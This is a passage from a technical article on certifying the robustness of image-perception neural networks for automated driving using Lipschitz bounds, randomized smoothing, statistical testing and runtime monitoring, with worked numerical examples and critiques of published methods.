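1. Add a learned number to all the channels at each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
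2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and a sixteenth each to the right, up and down. Values that leave the grid at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias b.
5. Replace three-quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

In one formula, with p for the learned numbers, S for the shift and σ for the last step, the output is

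Z = σ(M·Rᵀ·S(R·(X + p)) + b)

p and b are the same for any two inputs, so they cancel out of the difference. The matrices preserve distances, and so does the shift, which only rearranges numbers. Taking absolute values never moves two numbers farther apart, so the block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At the end of the network, a pooling step takes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions, which can't increase distances either.

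The shift replaces a convolution by bringing in information from neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. This statement is false for kernels as large as the image. On a 3 × 3 image, for example, subtracting twice the mean from every pixel also preserves distances, and its kernel has nine non-zero entries. The statement holds for small kernels on large images. The block's constant depends only on the converse, that shifts preserve distances, which is always true.

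### Margins and accuracy

A 1-Lipschitz network with nearly equal scores would give valid but tiny certificates, so training also has to enlarge the margins. A simple loss for this is

max(0, √2·L·ε − M)

where M is the margin of the correct class and ε is the radius the engineer wants to certify. For the traffic light with a margin of 1.4 and L = 1, the loss is 0.014 at a target radius of 1 and 1.43 at a target radius of 2. GloRo, a method that Klas Leino and colleagues published in 2021, instead adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. The winning class beats this extra class only if its certified radius exceeds ε.

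Larger targets reduce accuracy because images of different classes can be close together. If two such images are a distance D apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than D, since the label has to change somewhere on the line between them. The table shows results for LipNeXt in the Euclidean norm. The fourth column assumes ImageNet images of the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

| Data | Parameters | Radius | Uniform change of the same size | Correct without disturbance | Correct and certified |
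|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 256 million | 36/255 | 0.65 grey levels | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 1.9 grey levels | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated training images | 512 million | 108/255 | 1.9 grey levels | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2 billion | 36/255 | 0.09 grey levels | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 0.66 grey levels | 41.0% | 22.4% |

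Ordinary ImageNet classifiers label well over 80 per cent of pictures correctly. The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks, and the one trained for the larger radius is 16 percentage points less accurate on undisturbed pictures. Larger networks can certify more images. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, the network with 256 million parameters certified fewer images at a radius of 108/255 than one with 64 million. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

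Estimating lane position involves a similar trade-off. A claim that covers a change of one grey level everywhere in a one-megapixel colour image limits the Euclidean constant to about 0.0147 m per unit. If the correct offsets for two images differ by 0.50 m, the network can be right about both only if the images are at least 0.50/0.0147, or 34, units apart. When the lane markings differ from the road by half the brightness range, the images need to differ in about 1,500 pixels, which is easily met. If fog reduces the contrast to a twentieth of the range, they need to differ in about 154,000 pixels, or 15 per cent of the image. A network built to be this stable would probably under-report the car's drift in fog.

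### Segmenting street scenes

The main perception result so far is in semantic segmentation. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Lipschitz-constrained version of DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation network. They constrained its convolutions, rescaled its branches as described above, and replaced batch normalization with layers that only subtract a mean. They left out attention because standard attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. They tested the network on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

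The margin at each pixel gives a certified radius for that pixel, as for any classifier. But a disturbance of size ε can move the scores for the whole image by at most L·ε in total, so its effect is shared among all the pixels. Massena and colleagues use this to limit how many pixels can be wrong at once. They set the radius to zero for pixels that are already wrong, sort all the radii from smallest to largest, and count how many of their squares can be added in that order before the total exceeds ε².

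For example, take four correctly labelled pixels with radii of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, and a disturbance of size 0.1. The disturbance is larger than each radius, so it could change any one of the pixels. The squares of the first three radii add up to 0.0083, which is within the limit of 0.01 (the square of the disturbance size), but the fourth brings the total to 0.0164. At least one pixel therefore keeps its label. If wrongly labelled pixels are not assigned a radius of zero, the same count gives the share of pixels that provably keep their current class. A vehicle could calculate that share while driving, because the calculation requires no labels.

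The network provably labels 81.8 per cent of pixels correctly at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3 per cent at 0.17. Running the network once and computing the certificate takes about 0.1 seconds in total on an A100, a data-centre graphics card.

The loss of accuracy is clearest in a different pair of networks, which Massena and colleagues trained for accuracy alone. The constrained network labelled 92.1 per cent of pixels correctly, and the unconstrained one 94.4 per cent. The mean IoU over all classes, which gives a small class as much weight as a large one, was 51.8 per cent for the constrained network and 64.6 per cent for the unconstrained one. The constrained network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the certified network had to be even less accurate.

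Results for pedestrians are far worse than for the image as a whole. The IoU for the class "person" is 47.4 per cent without any disturbance, but the guaranteed value falls to 31.8 per cent at a radius of 0.01 and 3.8 per cent at 0.1. People occupy few pixels, so a disturbance can concentrate its whole effect on them. The calculation is pessimistic because it allows for every change in the scores of size L·ε, including changes that no image could produce. However, the formula printed for this class leaves out the division by √2 that the other certificates include. If the software also left it out, the 3.8 per cent guarantee is valid only up to a radius of 0.07.

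These radii are tiny compared with disturbances on the road. A colour image of this size has 3.1 million values, and a Euclidean change of 0.1 spread evenly over them is about a seventieth of a grey level. An 8-bit image can't change by less than one grey level, so in practice a radius of 0.1 allows a one-level change in at most 650 of those values. The following disturbances are invented but ordinary:

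| Disturbance | Euclidean size | Multiple of the 0.1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise with a standard deviation of one grey level | 7 | 70 |
| Raindrop covering 50 × 50 pixels and changing them by 50 grey levels | 17 | 170 |
| Haze that lightens the whole image by 20 grey levels | 139 | 1,400 |

The network may well cope with all three, but the certificate covers none of them.

### Averaging over noise

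Randomized smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues' smoothed detector uses, sets the Lipschitz constant without constraining the network. A smoothed classifier returns the most common label over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For example, a classifier might return "left" below a brightness of 0.605 and "right" above it. Its output jumps at 0.605, so it has no Lipschitz constant. With noise, the probability of "right" at brightness x is Φ((x − 0.605)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Applying the inverse Φ⁻¹ to this probability gives (x − 0.605)/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ.

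According to a theorem that Brau and colleagues cite, no classifier can exceed this slope. However erratic the network is, Φ⁻¹ of its smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, so the constant depends only on the noise the engineer chose. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the label can't change within a Euclidean radius of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

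An engineer has to estimate p from samples. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies of the traffic light as "red", p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 per cent confidence, because 0.9931 to the power 1,000 is about 0.001. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25·2.46, or 0.62. If it classified all of 10,000 copies as "red", the radius would be 0.80.

The same arithmetic, (1 − η)ᴺ, was of little help for sampled slopes, because even a tiny share of steeper inputs can violate the requirement. In smoothing, the theorem is stated in terms of the share of copies that give a different result, and its guarantee covers every disturbance within the resulting radius. The 99.9 per cent confidence is still valid even if the network has a narrow steep strip that all 1,000 copies miss.

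As with the smoothed detector, the guarantee covers only the smoothed version, so at 30 frames per second and 1,000 copies per frame the vehicle has to run the network 30,000 times per second. The underlying network also has to recognize very noisy images, since a σ of 0.25 is 64 grey levels. Sampling the slopes of an unmodified network happens once, before sale, and adds no computation while the vehicle is running.

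Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1 per cent, and because higher confidence takes many more copies. At 30 frames per second, 0.1 per cent would permit one wrong certificate about every 33 seconds. The computation smoothing requires in operation is a stronger objection, because higher confidence takes little extra computation if the copies are unanimous. With the same number of copies, reducing the permitted error to one in a billion lowers the radius in the example from 0.62 to 0.51, and three times as many copies would restore it.

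SegCertify applies smoothing to segmentation by testing the vote at every pixel and abstaining where it is too close. Massena and colleagues ran it on an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained with noise, allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error, and counted abstentions as mistakes.

| Radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Runs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Constrained network | 81.8% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
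| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 53.5% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Constrained network | 77.3% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 38.9% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 s |

SegCertify can certify little without a minimum number of runs. If a 0.1 per cent chance of error is divided among a million pixels, each pixel is allowed a chance of about one in a billion. With σ = 0.2 and a radius of 0.1, certifying a pixel then takes at least 57 runs, even if they all agree. With a few dozen more runs, SegCertify overtakes the constrained network, because the unconstrained network it uses is more accurate.

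Massena and colleagues conclude that their method is about 600 times faster for comparable certificates. Much of that difference in speed comes from SegCertify's statistical tests rather than from running the network. Going from 60 to 120 runs added only 3 seconds, so the tests, which are done for each pixel, probably took at least three-quarters of SegCertify's 63 seconds. Better software might shorten them. The comparison is also uneven because SegCertify's figures come from 100 images and the constrained network's come from the whole test set.

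### Norms from below and from above

A network's certificates are wrong if the software underestimates the norm of a layer. Power iteration, a popular way to calculate the norm of a matrix W, starts with a random vector v of length 1, repeatedly multiplies it by WᵀW and rescales it to length 1, then returns the length of Wv. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by W cannot make it longer than the norm of W, so the returned value is either exact or too low.

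The matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 2. Starting in the direction (1, 10), power iteration gives successive estimates of 1.01, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.98. An engineer who stopped at 1.78 would overstate the certified radius by 12 per cent. The errors multiply across the layers of a deep network, so if the estimate for each of ten layers is 2 per cent too low, the radius comes out 22 per cent too large.

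Gram iteration, which Brau and colleagues recommend for this reason, works on the matrix itself. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm of W. Replacing W with WᵀW squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the new Frobenius norm is a tighter upper bound. For the same matrix, the successive bounds are √5 ≈ 2.24, √(√17) ≈ 2.03 and 2.001. Rounding errors aside, stopping early makes the certified radius smaller but not invalid.

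Weight matrices designed to be orthogonal can also drift away from orthogonality during training. LipNeXt's training step multiplies each weight matrix by the exponential of a small matrix A, which it approximates as I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps. For a rotation by an angle t, this approximation lengthens every vector by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4). The excess is at most about two parts in ten million per step, but it accumulates because it is always positive. Hu and colleagues therefore reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. They train in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits, so a manufacturer should recompute the norms of the final weights in higher precision.

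### Faults in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the certifier published with GloRo. It relies on a method that can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, and they also found three faults in its software.

The most striking error appeared when weights were small. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier to 98.45 per cent accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its next-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This leaves the network's answers and its norm product essentially unchanged, but after enough repetitions the certifier returned far too small a constant. It certified 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found disturbances within that radius that changed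 the label of 8,682 of the certified images. A supplier could use this fault to pass off a fragile network as a robust one.

The certifier also wrongly approved any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the smallest disturbance can break such a tie. Anyone who knows the weights can search for an image that produces equal scores. The remaining fault came from floating-point arithmetic, which gave a constant of zero, and therefore an infinite certified radius, for networks with extremely small weights. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, the square of 10⁻²³ rounds to zero.

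Their replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematical proofs about the code. For each pair of classes i and j, the program bounds how fast the difference between their scores can change:

L_ij = (product of the norms of all layers but the last) × ‖row j − row i of the last layer‖

It calculates these bounds once, using exact fractions. It then certifies an output with winning class j only if the lead over every other class i is strictly greater than ε·L_ij, which rules out ties.

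The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks and assumes their arithmetic is exact, although they normally run in floating point. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain. The bound is also a product of norms, so it is useful only for networks trained to keep that product small. Even so, a manufacturer that has to qualify its software tools would find a certifier with a checked proof much easier to defend than one that has only passed its tests.

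### From the certified network to the one in the vehicle

The network in the vehicle usually differs from the one the engineers certified. They round its weights to save memory, compile it for the vehicle's processor, and process the camera image before the network receives it.

Rounding a network's weights can change its Lipschitz constant. The matrix for a 45-degree rotation has entries of 0.7071 and −0.7071. Rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/128, they become 0.7109 and −0.7109, and the matrix's norm rises from 1 to 1.0054. A LipNeXt network with 32 blocks has 64 orthogonal matrices, and if each norm rose by this much, the product of the norms would be 1.41. The traffic light's certified radius would fall from 0.99 to 0.70. To avoid the error, the engineer has to compute the bound from the rounded weights.

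Many processors also round the values passed between layers. This turns the network into a staircase like Goodfellow's, which has no Lipschitz constant. Compilation can change the results as well, because it may reorder sums. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the processor subtracts first. An engineer can allow for both effects with an error term. If every score in the vehicle is within η of the certified network's score throughout the region, the label can't change as long as

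√2·L·‖δ‖ + 4·η < M

where M is the margin in the vehicle. The factor is 4 because two scores can each be wrong by η both before and after the disturbance. With η = 0.05, the traffic light's radius falls from 0.99 to 0.85. For a lane position, the largest shift becomes L·ε + 2·η.

The value of η has to hold for every input in the region. Comparing the two versions on 10,000 recorded frames gives only the largest difference observed, which is another sampled estimate. To prove a value for η, the engineer has to track the rounding errors through the layers. This is easier for a network whose layers all have norm 1, because later layers don't amplify earlier errors and the engineer can add them up.

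Image processing before the network has its own Lipschitz constant, which multiplies the network's. Many systems divide pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, which multiplies the constant by 4.4. A radius of 0.99 in the scaled values is therefore 0.22 in pixel values between 0 and 1. Cameras also brighten dark areas, often with a curve close to x^(1/2.2). The curve's slope is about 0.7 at half brightness but about 20 at a thousandth of full brightness, so a certificate for the processed image covers much smaller changes in light at night. Averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels helps the manufacturer because it halves the Euclidean constant.

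Rounding a colour image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels to 8 bits typically changes it by about 2 in the Euclidean norm, 20 times the radius of 0.1 certified on Cityscapes. A certificate with that radius can describe changes to the stored image, but not to the light that reaches the sensor.

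## Choosing the input regions and covering the gaps between them

A local Lipschitz constant holds only inside its region, so the argument that a perception network is stable depends largely on which regions are chosen.

The simplest input region is the set of all possible images, where each pixel value can be anything from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues report that verification over this set always produces counterexamples, and that experts reject them because no camera would record such images, some of which have no texture at all. To use a smaller region, an engineer has to describe it in terms a verification tool can use, such as distance from a recorded frame, a range of some physical quantity, or a range of an image generator's inputs.

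### Balls around recorded frames

Most certificates cover a ball around a recorded frame. Defining the ball requires no model of the weather or the camera, and it includes every kind of disturbance no larger than its radius.

Few ordinary disturbances to a camera image are small in the Euclidean or maximum norm. If a parked car takes two one-megapixel colour images of the same scene, with sensor noise that has a standard deviation of one grey level, the images are about 9.6 apart in the Euclidean norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The largest difference in any single value is about seven grey levels, so a ball with a maximum-norm radius of one grey level around the first image does not contain the second.

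Camera movement is harder to cover. If 1,000 pixels span a field of view of 50 degrees, turning the camera by 0.05 degrees shifts the picture by one pixel. At the edge of a lane marking, this can change a pixel by half the brightness range. Even if the values change smoothly between pixels, the one-grey-level ball contains only the images produced by turns of less than about 0.0004 degrees.

### Ranges of physical parameters

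An engineer can instead keep one frame and vary a physical quantity through a formula. A simple formula for haze replaces each pixel value v with

t·v + (1 − t)·a

where a is the brightness of the haze and t falls from 1 in clear air to 0 when the haze hides everything. For a given frame the formula is linear in t, so the engineer can add it to the network as an extra first layer. The combined network has one input instead of three million. If a is 0.7 and t falls to 0.5, a dark road pixel with a value of 0.2 rises to 0.45, a change of 64 grey levels.

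The proof covers only images that the formula can produce. In real fog, t depends on distance. If the visibility is 150 m, a car 20 m ahead keeps about two-thirds of its contrast and a car 100 m ahead keeps about a seventh, so no single t fits both. If the engineer knew the distance at every pixel, they could write a better formula that still has one parameter, but it would leave out the glow around headlamps and the droplets on the lens.

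When a camera turns sideways on its mount, it records almost the same picture as when the whole car turns. A network that receives only the picture can't distinguish the two, so it may be wrong to require a fixed output over a range of camera angles.

### Regions of a latent space

A generative model is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image resembling its training data. The images generated from a range of latent vectors can include changes that are hard to write as a formula, such as a worn lane marking or a different model of car. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2020) uses generative models whose latent vectors have 100 numbers.

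An input region defined by a generator omits any images the generator did not learn to produce, and nobody has a list of those. The generator also makes each image, which has thousands of values, from only 100 numbers. Its images therefore form a thin surface in the space of all possible images, and nearly every real photograph lies at least slightly off it.

| Region | Real disturbances it contains | Real disturbances it omits |
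|---|---|---|
| Maximum-norm ball, radius of one grey level | Rounding to 8 bits; very faint patterns over the whole image | Ordinary sensor noise, raindrops, visible camera movement |
| Euclidean ball, radius 6.8, one-megapixel colour image | A change of one grey level everywhere; a stronger change in a small patch | Haze, most camera movement |
| Range of t for one recorded frame | Uniform haze of any strength in the range | Uneven fog, droplets, sensor noise, every other scene |
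| Range of latent vectors | Changes of scene and appearance that the generator learned | Rare objects and camera faults missing from its training data |

An engineer can combine regions, for example by adding a small ball around every hazy image to allow for noise.

### From tested inputs to the inputs between them

A vehicle will encounter frames that lie in none of these regions. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), gives a condition for extending results from samples to a whole set. The survey covers systems with unknown equations of motion, but the condition applies equally to a perception network.

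Let h be the error at an input minus the error allowed, so the requirement is h ≤ 0. Let μ be the highest value of h at any tested input, and let ϱ be the covering radius, the largest distance from any input to the nearest tested one. If L is a Lipschitz constant of h, the requirement holds everywhere when

μ + L·ϱ ≤ 0

because h can rise by at most L·ϱ between a tested input and its untested neighbours. Suppose the allowed error is 0.10 m and the worst error in the tests is 0.05 m. The gaps may then add 0.05 m, so ϱ can be at most 0.05/L. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and the engineer measures distance in the maximum norm, the test grid needs 10·L points along each axis.

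| Number of inputs | Tests needed if L = 1 | If L = 5 | If L = 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 510 |
| 2 | 100 | 2,500 | 260,100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 133 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 16 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3,072 (a small colour photograph) | 10³⁰⁷² | about 10⁵²¹⁹ | about 10⁸³¹⁸ |

Real road images fill only a tiny part of the space in the last row. But even if they varied in just 20 independent ways and L were 1, the grid would need 10²⁰ tests. At 30 tests per second, that would take about 100 billion years.

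The condition also needs a value of L that is valid in the gaps between samples, which the engineer hoped to learn from the tests. The ten samples used earlier for the brightness network have a covering radius of 0.05. The gradient is 1 at every sample, so using 1 as L would imply that each output is within 0.05 m of the output at the nearest sample. But the output is 0.65 m at a brightness of 0.601 and 1.15 m at the nearest sample, which has a brightness of 0.65, so the two outputs differ by 0.50 m. The steepest slope between any two samples is 6, and using that as L would still allow a difference of only 0.30 m.

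L is the Lipschitz constant of the error, so it has to account for changes in the true answer as well as in the network's output. Haze does not change the car's true offset from the lane, but moving the car 1 m sideways changes it by 1 m.

An engineer can prove a separate bound for each cell of a grid instead of using a single constant for the whole space. Neighbouring cells touch, so the bounds on the change within each cell can be added along a line that crosses them. For the brightness network, the cells from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.60 to 0.61 and 0.61 to 0.70 have constants of 1, 51 and 1. Between brightness values of 0.59 and 0.62, the offset can therefore change by at most 0.01 + 0.51 + 0.01 = 0.53 m, which equals the actual change. Separate balls around recorded frames don't touch, so their constants can't be combined this way.

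The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten cells per axis and six parameters give a million cells. Linear bound propagation took 30 seconds per proof for the CIFAR-10 network, and at that rate a million proofs would occupy one graphics card for 347 days.

### What a short list of parameters assumes

The covering problem is manageable when the inputs vary in only a few physical parameters. With two parameters and an L of 5, the grid in the table has 2,500 points, which a simulator can render in an afternoon. Cohen and colleagues saw a similar advantage when they limited the changes in their runway images to uniform brightening.

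The saving depends on the parameters capturing everything that matters and on the rendered images matching real ones. If every real image lies within one grey level of a rendered one, and the network has a maximum-norm constant of 25.5 m per unit, the mismatch can move the offset by up to 0.10 m, which is the lane-offset network's entire tolerance. If the engineer measured the mismatch by comparing only some real images with rendered ones, the figure of one grey level is only an estimate from that sample.

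Varying the haze in each of 10,000 recorded frames gives 10,000 separate lines through the space of images, but leaves the gaps between scenes uncovered. Covering the scenes as well requires simulator parameters for the road, the other vehicles and the position of the sun, and adding these soon puts the grid back in the lower rows of the table.

### What 99 per cent of inputs refers to

A manufacturer that can't cover every input may settle for a statistical claim. By the earlier (1 − η)ᴺ formula, 459 independent samples without a failure give 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of inputs drawn from the same distribution meet the requirement.

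Suppose a network fails only in fog, and fog makes up 0.5 per cent of the sampled distribution. The probability that 459 samples include no foggy frames is about 10 per cent. Even if the samples include fog and the network passes, the claim is consistent with failures in up to 1 per cent of frames. In a place where fog makes up 10 per cent of driving, the network could fail in 10 per cent of frames without contradicting the original claim.

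The claim extends to a new distribution if the manufacturer can limit how much that distribution differs from the sampled one. If no kind of frame is more than five times as common in service as in the samples, a failure rate of 1 per cent can rise to at most 5 per cent. There is no such limit for a kind of frame that the sampling could never produce. Cheng and colleagues took their data for the Audi network from one segment of the German A9 motorway. The data varied in weather and lane, but a percentage calculated from them would describe only that segment.

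The samples also have to be independent, and frames from the same drive are not. One hundred drives of an hour each, at 30 frames per second, give 10.8 million frames. If the drives are independent, picking one random frame from each gives only 100 independent samples. If the network fails on none of them, the engineer can claim with 99 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 4.5 per cent of frames. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 459 drives, again with no failures in the sampled frames.

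Samari and colleagues describe a generalization, called the scenario approach, that lets engineers use the same samples to choose settings. With no settings to choose, its condition reduces to the (1 − η)ᴺ formula. With ten settings, the same claim requires about 2,000 samples instead of 459. The choice of settings also has to be a convex optimization problem. Each sample should come from a separate run of the system, so Samari and colleagues consider the approach better suited to simulators than to real equipment.

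They also point out that a Lipschitz constant can remove the exempt 1 per cent. With enough random samples, the gaps between them are probably small, and the constant limits how much the output can change inside those gaps. The resulting claim covers every input and holds with a stated confidence. The constant must be valid in the gaps, so an estimate from samples is not enough.

### A Lipschitz bound with a probability attached

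Mangal and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. The property they want to prove is that, for two random inputs x and x′ no more than r apart,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖ with probability at least 1 − η

Their algorithm, PROLIP, works on one box in the latent space of a generator at a time:

1. Compute an interval for each pixel value that contains everything the generator can produce from the box.
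2. Bound every entry of the network's Jacobian over those intervals, and take the norm of the result as the Lipschitz bound.
3. Compute the probability that two independent latent vectors both fall in the box. This is easy because each number in a latent vector follows a standard normal distribution.

Mangal and colleagues prove that a random pair falls in the box and obeys the bound with at least the probability from step 3. This probability has no sampling error, unlike a percentage from test drives. But it is calculated for scenes drawn from the generator, so it applies to the road only to the extent that the generator produces scenes as often as they occur in real driving.

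They ran PROLIP on a digit classifier with boxes around five random latent vectors. When the boxes extended 0.00001 to either side in each dimension, the bounds were between 10.7 and 17.5. At both 0.001 and 0.1, the bound was 115.4 for all five boxes. This is because the intervals from step 1 spanned every possible pixel value, so PROLIP was bounding the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. For a larger network that classifies small photographs, the bound was above 5 × 10¹⁴ even for the smallest boxes.

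A random latent vector is also extremely unlikely to fall in one of these boxes. With 100 latent dimensions, the probability that a single draw falls in a box extending 0.1 to either side of a typical random vector is about 10⁻¹³¹. A box around zero must extend about 4 to either side to contain 99 per cent of random pairs, and the bound there would again be 115.4. For this classifier, PROLIP therefore improves on a global bound only in boxes that practically never contain the latent vector of a random image.

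Mangal and colleagues also sketch a search that would add up the probabilities of many boxes, but they did not implement it or specify how it should choose the boxes. Splitting the latent space creates another problem because the property concerns pairs of inputs. If the space is split into 1,000 equally likely boxes, two random inputs fall in the same box with probability 0.001, so the probabilities would add up to only 0.001 even if PROLIP succeeded in every box.

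The property concerns only close pairs, which share a box more often than other pairs do. But the search as sketched stops when the total over all pairs reaches 1 − η, a condition that Mangal and colleagues acknowledge is stricter than necessary. Dividing the total by the probability that a pair is close would correct this, but this requires an upper bound on that probability, and adding up boxes gives only a lower bound.

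### Estimating the error that remains

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) present a method, developed for driverless freight trains, for estimating how often a network misses an obstacle. They analyze the network's layers and sort images into classes by how the network processes them, instead of covering the input space with balls. The number of classes doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, so it need not grow exponentially with the resolution.

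The test uses batches of random images, each large enough to include at least one image from every known class. If p̄ is the average share of missed obstacles over w batches and s is the standard deviation between batches, the upper confidence limit is

p̄ + t·s/√w

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. Peleska and colleagues calculate a limit for missed obstacles but not for false alarms, which make the train less available without making it unsafe.

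The researchers illustrate the method with fictitious numbers because no public data set of real railway obstacles existed. They assume ten types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, so there are 165 classes of each. If each kind of error affects 2 per cent of images and is spread evenly over its classes, each class has a probability of about 0.00012.

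On those assumptions, a batch needs about 86,000 independent images to have a 99 per cent chance of including all 330 classes. If ten such batches had an average miss rate of 2 per cent, with the scatter expected from independent draws, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 2.04 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Random testing can therefore measure an error rate of a few per cent quite precisely, but this requires collecting and labelling about 860,000 independent images.

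Peleska and colleagues include in their model a separate probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has found yet. Like any other percentage, this estimate depends on the sampling distribution. It gives no perturbation radius, so a manufacturer could use it alongside a Lipschitz bound but not in place of one.

### Checking the region while driving

Cheng and colleagues accept a proof that covers only a limited set of images if the vehicle checks whether each new image lies in that set. For the Audi network, they define the set by running the training images through the network and recording the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a layer close to the output. If one neuron's values range from −0.1 to 0.6 in the training images, the proof applies only when its value is in that range, and a monitor in the vehicle raises a warning when it isn't.

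Recording a separate range for each neuron often leaves the set too large for a proof. Suppose two neighbouring neurons both range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. Their ranges allow every point in a square, although the real values stay in a narrow band along its diagonal. Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also record the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In this example, the extra limit removes 81 per cent of the square.

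A monitor of this kind can produce many false alarms. If N training frames and one new frame come independently from the same distribution, the probability that the new frame pushes a given neuron outside its recorded range is at most 2/(N + 1). With 100,000 training frames and 1,000 neurons, up to 2 per cent of ordinary frames could trigger a warning. At 30 frames per second, warnings could come as often as every 1.7 seconds on average. Widening the recorded ranges reduces false alarms, but the proof must then cover a larger set.

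The monitor also gives no warning if a disturbance causes the early layers to output values typical of a straight road when the image shows a right-hand bend. A Lipschitz bound proved over the monitored set has the same limitation, since it only restricts how far the output moves when those internal values change. To bound the effect of changes to the image, an engineer has to multiply it by a Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers.

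Checking the image itself would avoid this, but the verified balls are so small that sensor noise alone moves an image out of its ball. A monitor that compared each frame with 10,000 recorded ones would therefore give a warning on almost every frame.

### Enlarging the verified set

Some warnings come from ordinary scenes missing from the training data, and the manufacturer will want to add these scenes to the verified set. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) show how a Lipschitz constant L can extend an existing proof. If each new input lies within a distance κ of the old set, its output lies within L·κ of an output already covered. The engineer widens the proved output range by L·κ and checks that the wider range is still acceptable.

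In an example from Cheng and Yan, a network has two inputs, each between 1 and 2, and a proof shows that its output lies in [1, 8]. Any output in [−10, 10] is safe. An engineer wants to allow inputs from 0.99 to 2.01. The new points farthest from the original region are the corners, at a distance of √(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014, which Cheng and Yan round up to 0.02. With a Lipschitz constant of 100, the output can move by at most 100·0.02 = 2, so the range grows to [−1, 10], which is still safe.

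The range in the example already reaches the upper limit, so a constant of 101 would exceed it, giving 10.02. Without the rounding, the range would be about [−0.4, 9.4], and any constant up to 141 would be low enough.

Cheng and Yan require the Lipschitz constant to hold over the whole input space because it must cover pairs with one input in the old set and one outside it. If an engineer extended the brightness range from [0.50, 0.60] to [0.50, 0.61] using the old local constant of 1, the predicted maximum would be 0.61 m instead of the true 1.11 m.

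The method suits small extensions of the input range. For a one-megapixel colour image, allowing every value to go 0.01 beyond its old range gives a Euclidean κ of 17.3, so a Lipschitz constant of 100 would widen the output range by 1,730 on each side. In the maximum norm, κ would be only 0.01, but the Lipschitz constant in that norm may be much larger.

### After retraining

Unlike enlarging the set, retraining changes the network's weights, so the old constant describes a network that is no longer in the vehicle. For example, the brightness network has a constant of 1 when both thresholds are 0.60. Moving the second threshold to 0.6001 changes the output by at most 0.005 m but raises the constant to 51. The manufacturer therefore has to establish the constant again after every retraining, however small the changes to the weights.

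The stability claim itself may still hold if the manufacturer can prove a limit η on the difference between the old and new outputs. The manufacturer then only has to add 2·η to the old bound, the same error term as for rounding and compilation. In the example, that gives 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 m for an ε of 0.02, well within the tolerance of 0.10 m. Cheng and Yan mention ReluDiff, a method that compares two networks directly.

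For retrained networks, Cheng and Yan reuse the ranges that the old proof established for each layer. If every layer of the new network still maps its old input range into its old output range, the old conclusion about the network's output holds. Checking each layer is a separate small problem, so several computers can work on different layers at the same time.

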